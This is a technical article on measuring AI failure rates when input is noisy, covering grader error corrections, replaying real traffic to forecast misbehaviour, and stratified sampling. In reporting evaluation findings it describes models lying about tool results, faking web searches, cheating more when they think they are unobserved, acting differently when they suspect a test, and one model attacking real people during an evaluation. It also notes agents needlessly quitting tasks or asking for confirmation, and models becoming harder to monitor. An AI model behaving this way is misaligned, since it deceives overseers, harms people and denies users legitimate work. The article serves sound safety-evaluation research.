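Claude 4 Sonnet remained about as helpful even though it abandoned 72% of its tasks. Its helpfulness score was only about 1 out of 3 to begin with, and Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly. ToolEmu also sets up situations in which agents are likely to fail. In ordinary use most tasks are safe to complete, so an agent that quits readily would lose much more helpfulness. A developer should run the same instructions on ordinary tasks and count how often the agent stops for no good reason.

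The study tested vague requests, not failing tools. Its detailed instructions also cover an agent that lacks information about the current situation, as it would after a tool error, but whether they prevent unsafe workarounds after such errors is untested. GPT-5's small increase in safety suggests that newer models, which start from a higher baseline, may gain less from the instructions.

Compaction can also remove the instruction to quit, so it should go in a system message that the software preserves. Even then, it might not have saved Yue's emails, because an agent that has lost the constraint will quit only if deleting emails seems risky in itself.

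## Judging the responses when the input was noisy

A grader has to label every response to get a failure rate, and the grader is usually another AI model because there are too many responses for people to read. When the input is noisy, the labels "safe" and "unsafe" are too coarse, since a response can be safe by accident. For example, if a caller asks how to make a bomb, the assistant might hear "balm" and give a recipe for skin cream.

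### Labels for misunderstandings

The label "safe by accident" comes from Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *MSTS*, a test of models that answer questions about pictures. One request was "Should I drink all of this?" with a photo of bleach. The seven open models, all from 2024, gave accidentally safe answers 28.5% of the time on average. xGen-MM had the highest rates of both unsafe answers (14.0%) and accidentally safe ones (54.0%). Röttger and colleagues warn that a model that is safe only because it misunderstands might give unsafe answers if it were slightly more capable.

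Savoldi and colleagues judge each RedVox answer by whether the model understood the request and whether it helped with it. They then label the answer safe, safe by accident, controversial or unsafe. An answer counts as safe only if the model understood the request and discouraged it.

GPT-realtime-2 gave unsafe answers to 1.1% of requests, but another 9.9% of its answers were safe by accident, because it had not understood the request. If it had understood those requests and treated them like the others, its unsafe rate would have been about 1.2%. If it had complied with all of them, the rate would have been 11.0%. The accidental share was 16% in German and 8% in English, so the unsafe rate is a less reliable guide to the model's safety in German than in English.

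The effect is much larger in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026). Its four labels for responses are harmful compliance, safe response, comprehension failure, and indeterminate, which covers empty or garbled output. Five small open-weight models received 300 harmful requests in plain text and in six altered forms, such as text with digits in place of letters. The altered forms were deliberate encodings, so the results don't show how often natural noise causes failures.

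Replacing letters with digits reduced harmful compliance from 22.9% to 2.4%, mostly because the models failed to understand the requests. Of the 343 cases where a model had complied with the plain request, 242 became comprehension failures and only 67 became safe responses. Some models answered a different, harmless request. For example, Mistral 7B responded to an encoded request about ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*, and Gemma 3 4B responded to one about making a chemical with plans for a pineapple-themed birthday party. If responses had been labelled only as harmful or not harmful, the models would have seemed almost ten times safer on the encoded requests.

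The labels can also show that an improvement is real. When the altered text contained invisible characters, Gemma 2 9B's harmful compliance fell from 12.0% to 0.7% with no comprehension failures, so the model was refusing more often.

Requests for clarification are difficult to classify. Röttger and colleagues classify "Could you repeat that?" as safe by accident, while RedVox classifies it as controversial. Maddula's scheme counts it as a comprehension failure if the model wrongly claims that the input is unintelligible. For natural noise, requests for clarification should have their own label, because they are the best answer when the input is unreadable but a poor one otherwise.

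Short refusals are also ambiguous. A model that replies "I can't help with that" may have understood the whole request or only one alarming word. Maddula counts such replies as safe and acknowledges that they don't show whether the model understood. A tester can check by asking the model, in a separate run, what the user wanted.

### What the grader should see

A grader that sees only the degraded input may misread it the same way the model did. The skin cream recipe then looks like a good answer to a harmless question. The grader therefore counts too few misunderstandings and, if it doesn't recognise a harmful request, too few unsafe answers.

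A grader given only the clean input can judge harm better, but it has no record of what the model received. If static drowned out half the sentence, the grader may mark a sensible request to repeat it as evasive.

Showing the grader both versions avoids these errors but introduces hindsight bias, because a garbled sentence looks easier to read once the grader knows what it says. Maddula's grader saw both versions and seems to have labelled too many responses as comprehension failures. A person checked 29 of these labels on the hardest altered forms and agreed with 19. Of the other ten responses, the person judged six safe and two harmful.

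Harm and understanding are probably best graded separately. To judge harm, the grader can see the clean request and the response without being told which version the model received, so it treats both halves of a clean–noisy pair the same way. To judge understanding, it needs both versions of the request and the result of the earlier check on whether a person could recover the meaning.

Giving an AI grader more information helps only if the grader uses it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI graders and found that they could learn from new information but were unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their assumptions. This is a particular concern for agents, because a usually harmless action, such as deleting an email, becomes a failure when the user has said to wait.

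### How well RedVox's grader agreed with people

RedVox's grader, GPT-5.5, received the request as text and the response, but not the audio. The text was enough for written requests with a noise clip, because the noise did not hide any words. For spoken requests, the grader used a transcript by Whisper. If Whisper transcribed the speech incorrectly, the grader could mistake a correct answer for a misunderstanding.

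To validate the grader, GPT-5.5, two people labelled each of 250 responses and a third settled disagreements. GPT-5.5 gave the same label to only 57% of the responses that people had labelled unsafe. Only four of its 51 errors confused safe with unsafe, and the rest involved the controversial category. If unsafe and controversial are merged, the published figures imply that it flagged 78 of 98 problematic responses (80%) and 8 of 152 safe ones (5%).

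The validation is much less informative about misunderstandings, because people found only nine in the 250 responses. GPT-5.5's agreement with people was 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but a grader that never reported a misunderstanding would have scored about 0.96. The 9.9% for GPT-realtime-2 therefore relies on a label that has hardly been validated. A developer testing noisy input should deliberately include many misunderstood requests in the validation set.

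Some responses may also go ungraded. Savoldi and colleagues submitted more than 62,000 responses for grading, and OpenAI's moderation system blocked 300. They checked 50 of those, found them all safe, and labelled all 300 as safe. This makes little difference in RedVox, where failures are common, but it could matter where failures are rare. If six of the 300 had been unsafe, they would have added about 10 failures per 100,000 responses, and a random check of 50 would have missed all six about a third of the time.

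### False alarms when failures are rare

Suppose a model fails in 10 of 100,000 responses. The grader catches 90% of failures, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable responses, which is its false-positive rate. It then flags 9 real failures and

99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100

acceptable responses. The reported rate is 109 per 100,000, almost eleven times the true rate. As in the example of GPT-4o's voice classifier, most of the alarms are false, and only about 8% of the flags are real.

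Real rates can be this low. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 10 per 100,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This estimate describes users' messages rather than model failures, but the measurement problem is the same.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports failure rates mostly between 1 and 100 per 100,000 responses. These rates come from AI graders that the researchers describe as validated but possibly imperfect. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would by itself produce about 100 false alarms per 100,000 responses. The researchers use the same graders before and after a model's release, so a close match between the two rates doesn't show that either is correct.

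### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the grader's error rates are known, one can work backwards from the flag rate to the true rate. Epidemiologists have done this since 1978 with a formula named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI graders. Let π be the true failure rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. The grader flags a share s of the failures and a share f of everything else, so the flag rate is

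p = sπ + f(1 − π) = f + (s − f)π.

Solving for π gives

π = (p − f) / (s − f).

In the example, p is 108.99 per 100,000 before rounding and f is 100 per 100,000, so

π = (108.99 − 100) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 8.99 / 0.899 = 10 per 100,000.

The same equation shows that the uncorrected rate is too high whenever the true failure rate π is below f / (f + 1 − s), because false alarms then outnumber missed failures. For this grader, that threshold is about 1%.

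Correcting for the grader's errors can produce impossible results. In RedVox, the grader flagged 4.3% of GPT-realtime-2's answers as unsafe or controversial, which is below the grader's estimated false-positive rate of 5%, so the corrected rate is negative. The same calculation raises Voxtral's rate from 40% to 47%. These corrections are rough because the error rates come from a small sample pooled over all eight models, but they leave it unclear whether most of GPT-realtime-2's flagged answers were actually unsafe or controversial.

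*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to an AI classifier of peer-review comments and sets any negative estimate to zero. The classifier made three false alarms on 94 examples, so any flag rate below 3.2% becomes zero. A calibration set of this size is too small to measure failures that occur once in 10,000 responses.

The variance formula in Lee, Zeng and colleagues shows how much data the correction needs:

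Var(π) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)².

Here n is the number of test responses, and people have labelled m₀ acceptable responses and m₁ failures for calibration. When π is tiny, the last term is close to zero, so nearly all the labels should go to acceptable responses. But even with 100,000 test responses and 10,000 labelled acceptable ones, the example gives an estimate of 10 per 100,000 with a standard error of 37 per 100,000. If the false-positive rate were known exactly, the standard error would still be 12 per 100,000, because the number of false alarms varies by chance.

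### When noise changes the grader's errors

Noise can also affect the grader. A model that misinterprets a noisy request may write strange text, which a grader may mistake for harmful text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that AI graders become less reliable when responses differ from those used to validate them. The two graders in *SafeStart* disagreed widely on a set of changed responses that included a lot of degenerate text.

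Suppose noise leaves the true failure rate at 10 per 100,000 but doubles the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Per 100,000 responses | Clean input | Noisy input |
|---|---|---|
| True failures | 10 | 10 |
| Real failures flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Acceptable responses flagged | 100 | 200 |
| All flags | 109 | 209 |
| Corrected with the clean error rates | 10 | 121 |
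| Corrected with separate error rates | 10 | 10 |

Noise has no effect here, but the uncorrected flags make it look as if it nearly doubles the failure rate. Correcting both rates with the error rates for clean input makes the estimate worse, and noise then appears to multiply failures by twelve. Only calibrating separately for clean and noisy input gives the right answer.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem when comparing two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one AI grader rated it 12.7 points less accurate. A correction that used the same error rates for both models increased this false gap to 33.0 points. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

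With separate error rates, the estimated difference was −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −63.5 to +52.8. Separate calibration removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each group, with its uncertainty, as a measure of grader quality, and making weaker claims when s − f is low or differs between groups. A high s − f isn't enough when failures are rare. In the invented example, it is about 0.9 for both clean and noisy input, yet false alarms outnumber real failures by more than ten to one.

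Noise can also lower the grader's sensitivity, which makes noise look safer than it is. If the grader caught 90% of failures on clean input and 60% on noisy input, the same ten failures would produce nine correct flags on clean input and six on noisy input. Detectors that don't read the response can have this problem too. David and colleagues found that ordinary typing errors lowered the detection rate of a probe that reads a model's internal state.

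### Having people read the flags

When failures are rare, it is much cheaper for people to read every flagged response than to measure the false-positive rate precisely. In the example, they would read 318 responses and find nine real failures in each group. Dividing by the sensitivity gives

9 / 0.9 = 10 per 100,000,

with a standard error of about 3 instead of 37. To get the false-positive rate alone to a standard error of 5 per 100,000, people would have to label about 400,000 acceptable responses. The reviewers should read the clean and noisy flags in random order without knowing which is which.

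This removes false alarms but can't recover failures that the grader missed. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI grader in a commercial system for customer transactions caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. A near-zero flag rate from such a grader is almost no evidence of the true failure rate. Reading a random sample of unflagged responses helps when failures are common. But in the example only one response in 100,000 is a missed failure, so a sample of a few thousand would almost certainly contain none.

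To estimate sensitivity, a developer therefore needs a separate collection of confirmed failures, some from clean inputs and some from noisy ones. These can come from past incidents, other models, or people who write them for the purpose. Failures that people write may be more obvious than real ones, which would make the sensitivity estimate too high. If the grader's true sensitivity is 45% rather than the estimated 90%, the real failure rate is twice the estimate, which is a serious error but smaller than the elevenfold one from counting every flag.

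Lowering the grader's threshold catches more failures but also produces more false alarms, which is often worthwhile if people read the flagged responses anyway. People don't always agree either. Röttger and colleagues' annotators agreed on whether a response was safe or unsafe in 97.4% of cases, but on the exact type of response in only 79.9%. The clinicians who assessed ChatGPT's mental health answers for OpenAI agreed 71 to 77% of the time. At least two people should read each flagged response, and the developer should report how many confirmed failures they disagreed on. With only nine confirmed failures in each group, two disputed cases could create or hide an effect of noise.

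## Estimating failure rates by replaying real traffic

A developer who adds noise to clean requests has to guess how much noise real users produce. Replaying real conversations avoids this guess, because the messages already contain the typing errors, half-finished sentences and stray full stops that people sent. The closest existing method is Deployment Simulation, described in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) and in the longer paper by Williams and colleagues. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists it among the company's current methods. OpenAI designed it to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release, but a developer could adapt it to study noise.

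### The five steps

First, the researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an existing model and cut each conversation off after the sampled message. Second, the new model writes the next response in an environment that imitates the real product. Third, an automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. Fourth, AI graders with fixed instructions label the responses for each known kind of misbehaviour, and the share with each label becomes the forecast. Fifth, after release, the same graders measure the rate in real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare it with the forecast.

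If r(X → Y) is the failure rate when model X answers messages that people sent to model Y, and r(X) is the rate in X's own real use, the method relies on

r(X → Y) ≈ r(X).

Every eligible message has the same chance of selection, so slightly misspelt and badly garbled messages appear in their natural proportions. The estimated failure rate already averages over ordinary noise, so the developer doesn't need to weight it by how garbled each message is.

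In a replay, the new model writes only one response per conversation. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early experiments with several turns, but later turns may matter more when the input is noisy. The Amazon Echo in Portland sent its message only after mishearing several replies in a row, so a replay that stopped after the Echo's first response would have missed the failure.

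### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 behaviours, from hate speech to lying about a tool's output. They finalised these forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real rates. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

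The researchers compared the replay method with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Across three releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. With smaller changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. Most of the replay forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

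The replay correctly predicted that extremist content would become more common with GPT-5.4, but the real rate was about 3.5 times the forecast. The table shows rates per 100,000 responses for this and six other behaviours.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
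| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The replay predicted almost exactly the tripling in the rate of lying about tools. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. This behaviour occurred 21 times as often as predicted.

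The method did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. The replay scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Among the 11 behaviours whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it scored better on 8. However, a developer learns which rates have changed only after release. A replay is therefore most worthwhile when there is a reason to expect a change, such as a new speech component or a different model for summarising long histories. If nothing relevant has changed, last month's measured rates may predict the new ones just as well.

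Williams and colleagues also looked for the source of the errors by having GPT-5.4 answer messages that people had sent to GPT-5.4 itself. This splits the error into two factors:

r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [ r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.4) ] × [ r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) ].

The first factor differs from 1 if the replay environment is unlike the real product, and the second differs from 1 if people sent different messages to the two models. If the environment had matched the product exactly, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. So at least a factor of eight in the calculator-hacking error came from the environment. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model with different software from the real product, which they have since addressed.

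That is good news for ordinary forecasts, since it is easier to fix software than to correct for changes in what people ask. It is more worrying for noise tests, because failed tools and cut-off histories are part of the environment. A replay that reproduces the environment inaccurately may leave out the inputs the test is meant to cover.

### What the ChatGPT study left out

Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with file attachments from the ChatGPT study because the software could not process them, so the results do not cover scanned pages or uploaded photographs. They do not mention voice conversations. They also excluded traffic from the API, the service through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models. Telephone assistants and document processors are often built this way and probably receive much noisier input than a typed chat. The forecasts are best read as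 rates for typed ChatGPT conversations.

The 20 tracked behaviours are also an imperfect match for failures caused by noise. None covers an agent that takes an action the user has forbidden. "Fabricated facts" applies only when the model's written reasoning indicates that the information is untrue, so it would not cover a model that misreads a smudged dose without any sign of doubt. Needless requests for confirmation count as misbehaviour, so the grader has to distinguish them from justified requests to repeat an unreadable message.

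Lying about tools is the closest match because it includes inventing a tool's results. Its rate of about 207 per 100,000 does not separate cases that followed a tool failure from those that followed a normal result. A developer could separate them by having the software record whether the tool returned an error.

### What a replay has to preserve

The new model should receive the input as it reached the product, before any older model interpreted it. Suppose a speech recogniser turned a cough into the word "so". Replaying the transcript tests how the new model responds to "so", but a model that processes sound directly might have interpreted the cough differently or ignored it. The replay therefore needs the original recording, including the silence before and after the speech. For images, it needs the original file, processed with whatever resizing and compression the product applies. Saving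 the recording or image again in a lossy format could add damage that the user's input did not have, as happened with the ImageNet-C files.

For long conversations, the replay has to preserve the points where the software cut or summarised the history. A developer who loads the full conversation from a database accidentally restores what was removed. The new model can then read "do not delete anything until I confirm", although the old model received a summary without that instruction. If only the answering model changes, the developer can reuse the old summary. If the release also changes the summariser or how much history the model can read, the developer needs the full history and has to cut or summarise it again.

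Session length matters for the same reason. After incidents with a model that worked for long periods, OpenAI wrote that evaluations should match both the distribution and the length of real sessions. A sample of mostly short chats would rarely trigger compaction, and Summer Yue's small test inbox presumably never did.

Tool errors are harder to replay, because a new model may call different tools from the old one. Letting an unreleased model use live systems is also dangerous, since it might cause the damage the test was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues studied this problem using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. They had a second model imitate the tools. To make its answers realistic, they gave it the original session, the code as it had been at the time, a database of past tool calls and results, and read-only access to network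 services.

The original session is particularly useful for reproducing noise, because the simulator can return the same timeout or connection error if the new model makes the same call as the old one. The researchers consider this important because tool failures are linked to misalignment. But if the new model acts very differently, the simulator can only estimate whether a call would have failed.

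Another model tested the simulator's realism by comparing the real continuation of each session with a simulated one and trying to pick the real one. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The model was wrong 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time once the simulator had all the extra information.

This is a strong result for typical sessions, but it can hide missing errors. Imagine that 1% of real continuations contain a timeout and the simulator never produces one. Even if the judge recognised every one of those cases and guessed on all the others, the simulated version would still win

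0.99 × 50% = 49.5%

of the time. This happens to be the reported figure, though nothing suggests that the simulator really had this fault. A developer who cares about noise should also count timeouts, truncated results and other errors per 1,000 tool calls, and check that the simulated and real counts agree.

The replay should play recordings at their original speed and delay tool results as long as the real tools did. This timing is easy to overlook because a transcript doesn't include it, but a voice model that listens while it speaks needs the user's pauses at their real length, and an agent may behave differently when a result arrives after a minute than when it arrives at once. The replay also has to stop once the new model says something that would have changed the user's next words, because a recorded interruption makes no sense in reply to a different sentence.

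Even a perfect replay of user messages leaves out events where nobody meant to send a message and the product kept no record. To study false activations, a developer has to sample from the hours the product spends listening.

### Privacy and storage

A sample of voice traffic large enough for replay takes little storage. Uncompressed speech at 16,000 samples per second and two bytes per sample takes up 32 kilobytes per second, so 100,000 ten-second voice turns need 32 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. A service with ten million such turns a day would produce 3.2 terabytes a day if it kept everything, but a random sample is enough to estimate a failure rate.

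Privacy is a harder problem. For the ChatGPT study, OpenAI used conversations only from people who allowed their data to be used to improve models, automatically removed identifying information, and published only aggregate results. A voice can identify the speaker even if the words do not, and background noise may include the voices of relatives or strangers who never consented. Disguising the voices or removing the people in the background would also remove some of the noise being tested.

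A filter that replaces names with placeholders may also remove the typo in a misspelt name, or fail to recognise the name and leave it in, which would make the noisiest messages the least anonymous. A developer should check a small sample for both errors before relying on the filter.

One compromise is to keep raw recordings and images only from volunteers, replay them within a few weeks, and then delete them. For everyone else, the product could store only measurements, such as background loudness, image resolution, tool error codes and the number of compactions. The developer could use these to check whether the volunteers' inputs are as noisy as other people's. If 5% of the volunteers' calls have loud backgrounds and 15% of all calls do, the developer can give the volunteers' loud calls more weight.

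### When a model suspects a test

Realism also matters because models may behave differently when they think someone is testing them. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own conversations as real use or tests. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of replayed ones, and 98.9 to 100% of conversations from six groups of traditional evaluations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

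The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how someone might be overseeing or grading it. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of replayed ones, but in 62% of tests for scheming and 76% of tests for gaming a reward. On this measure too, replay was much closer to real use than the tests were.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can change its behaviour in either direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and tentative experiment with a task that tempted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

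In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six other models on long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six behaved worse in the evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Results shifted in one direction when agents were told the correct purpose and in the opposite direction when they were told an incorrect one.

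These tasks resemble tests in which tools fail, since a tool that stops working is an obstacle. An agent might take a simulated outage for a test of persistence and look for a way around it, or take it for a test of caution and stop. Neither response would be good evidence of what the agent does when a real server goes down.

In an extreme case in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task, a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

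The problem may be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's internal analysis, which linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse.

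Reading the model's reasoning may also become a less reliable check. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. This affects replays because the graders for several kinds of misbehaviour depend on the model's written reasoning. A low count of suspicious thoughts could then mean either that the model had none or that it no longer wrote them down.

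Artificial noise can reveal to a model that it is being tested, for example if the same café recording plays behind hundreds of unrelated requests or tools fail in a regular alternating pattern. The close match between real and replayed conversations in the ChatGPT study doesn't rule this out, because the figures cover all the conversations together. A developer should repeat the classification with noisy inputs only, comparing real noisy calls, replayed noisy calls and clean calls with added noise. If the model classifies mainly the last group as tests, the noise or the way it was added needs improving.

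### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside a company can't replay its private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Contributors received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to the release of their chats. Sheahan and Carroll sampled about 100,000 conversations and had newer models regenerate the last response in each.

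The forecasts were less accurate but still informative. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of their forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That accuracy is enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but not to detect when noise doubles a failure rate.

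Forecasts based on WildChat were least accurate for behaviours related to agents. For six of them, including lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Since 95% of all forecasts were within a factor of 11, a few extreme misses probably account for most of this difference. WildChat is also a poor source of long histories, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

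Public data has an advantage over private data for studying typing errors, because anyone can read the messages and check how another researcher classified them. An outside group could select messages with natural errors, correct the errors, and send both versions to several companies' models. This would test whether real typing errors have the effects that earlier studies found with artificial ones, though it would not give a reliable failure rate for any current product.

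### Separating the effect of noise

Williams and colleagues, like Sheahan and Carroll, report rates by behaviour and model but not by noise level. A developer with a replay system could add that breakdown by recording the noise level of each input and calculating separate rates for clean, lightly damaged and badly damaged inputs.

A higher rate among the damaged inputs would not prove that the damage caused it. People typing on a phone late at night may ask about different things than people at an office desk. Failure rates also change over time. In the ChatGPT study, the typical variation during one model's deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, though updates to OpenAI's instructions may explain part of this. It would therefore be a mistake to compare noisy calls from December with clean ones from June.

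A better method is to repair the noisy inputs and replay both versions. This produces pairs of clean and noisy inputs, as the usual method does by adding noise to clean inputs. The developer corrects the typing errors, replaces a timeout with the result the tool should have returned, or puts a lost instruction back into the summary. A person then checks that the repair hasn't changed what the user meant. Audio recordings are harder to repair because software that removes noise can also remove speech.

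Pairs also reduce the effect of an imperfect environment. If both versions fail half as often in replay as in real use, the ratio of their failure rates is still correct, but the difference is half what it should be. Pairs don't help if the replay has lost the noise, because then both versions are clean.

The remaining difficulty is that a replay may produce too few failures to show whether noise matters. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages, and splitting the sample by noise raises that threshold. Suppose a developer replays 300,000 messages, 10% of them noisy, and a failure normally occurs 10 times per 100,000 messages. The 30,000 noisy messages should produce three failures if noise has no effect and six if it doubles the rate. But even if noise has no effect, six or more failures would occur by chance about 8% of the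 time. To detect the effect reliably, the developer would have to replay many more noisy messages than a random sample contains and then correct for their overrepresentation.

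## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the sample

A test without a single failure still limits how high the failure rate can be. If the model fails on each input with probability p, and the inputs are independent, the chance of n acceptable responses in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper 95% confidence limit,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 2,000 noisy turns produce no failures, the developer can rule out only rates above 150 per 100,000. Most of the rates that OpenAI measured by replaying ChatGPT conversations were below 100 per 100,000, so a model with any of those problems could pass the test. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends considering other confidence levels, for which the limit is −ln(α)/n, where α is the accepted chance of error. At 99% confidence,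 the limit is 4.6/n, or 230 per 100,000 for 2,000 turns.

Medical researchers have the same problem when nobody in a drug trial suffers a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects and how many patients they studied. Both questions also apply to AI tests. If the grader catches only 45% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 2,000 clean results rises from 150 to 333 per 100,000. Playing 200 recordings ten times each also gives fewer than 2,000 independent tests, because a recording that made Whisper invent text once had about an 80% chance of doing so again. With failures like these, the limit is closer to 3/200, or 1,500 per 100,000.

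Much larger samples have the same limitation. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a million simulated conversations is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%,

and it would take 30 million to raise this to 95%. Recognising an unfamiliar kind of failure requires even more data. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice a new kind of misbehaviour if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 responses and allowance for up to ten new kinds, the lowest rate they could expect to detect was 2.9 per 100,000, almost seven times the 0.43 that the rule of three gives.

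A failure rate can be estimated as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of failures and N the number of responses. The estimate stays above zero even when a behaviour never appeared, so it can still be used to calculate ratios. For 2,000 responses with no failures, it gives 25 per 100,000. That number depends only on the size of the test, so a developer should report the upper limit on the failure rate instead.

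### Testing noisy input more often than it occurs

Williams and colleagues suggest using stratified sampling to study rarer failures. The developer divides traffic into groups, tests the riskier ones more heavily, and corrects for the uneven sampling when calculating the overall rate.

Suppose that 2% of turns are badly degraded and the model fails on 50 per 100,000 of them, while it fails on 1 per 100,000 of the rest. These numbers are invented. The overall rate is

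0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.98 per 100,000,

and about half of the failures occur on noisy turns. In a uniform sample of 100,000 turns, the developer would expect 2,000 noisy turns and one noisy failure. There is a 37% chance of seeing none. The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials, so no failures in those 2,000 turns would leave a limit three times the true rate.

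If half of the 100,000 tests use noisy turns, the expected number of noisy failures rises from 1 to 25. The relative error of a count is roughly one divided by its square root, so the relative error of the estimated failure rate on noisy turns falls from about 100% to about 20%.

To get the overall rate, the developer multiplies each stratum's measured rate by its share of real traffic:

r = Σ W_h × k_h / n_h,

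where W_h is the stratum's share of traffic, k_h its number of failures and n_h its number of tests. This is the same as giving each test the weight W_h / a_h, where a_h is the stratum's share of the tests. With an even split, a noisy turn has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and any other turn a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96.

One failure on a clean turn therefore counts as much as 49 on noisy turns. The developer expects only 0.5 failures on clean turns in 50,000 tests, and there is a 61% chance of seeing none. With 25 noisy failures, the estimated overall rate is 1.0 per 100,000 if there are no clean failures and about 3.0 if there is one. The error of the overall rate therefore stays at 71%, as with uniform sampling, although the noisy rate is much more precise.

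### The best split

For rare failures, the variance of the overall estimate is approximately

Var(r) ≈ (1/n) × [ W₁² p₁ / a + W₂² p₂ / (1 − a) ],

where n is the total number of tests, a is the share of tests on noisy turns, p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for noisy and other turns. The variance is lowest where its derivative with respect to a is zero, which gives

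a / (1 − a) = W₁√p₁ / (W₂√p₂).

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. In the example, the right-hand side is (0.02/0.98) × √50 = 0.144, so a is about 13%.

| Share of tests on noisy turns | Expected noisy failures | Error of noisy rate | Error of overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (uniform) | 1 | 100% | 71% |
| 13% (best for the overall rate) | 6.3 | 40% | 57% |
| 50% (even) | 25 | 20% | 71% |

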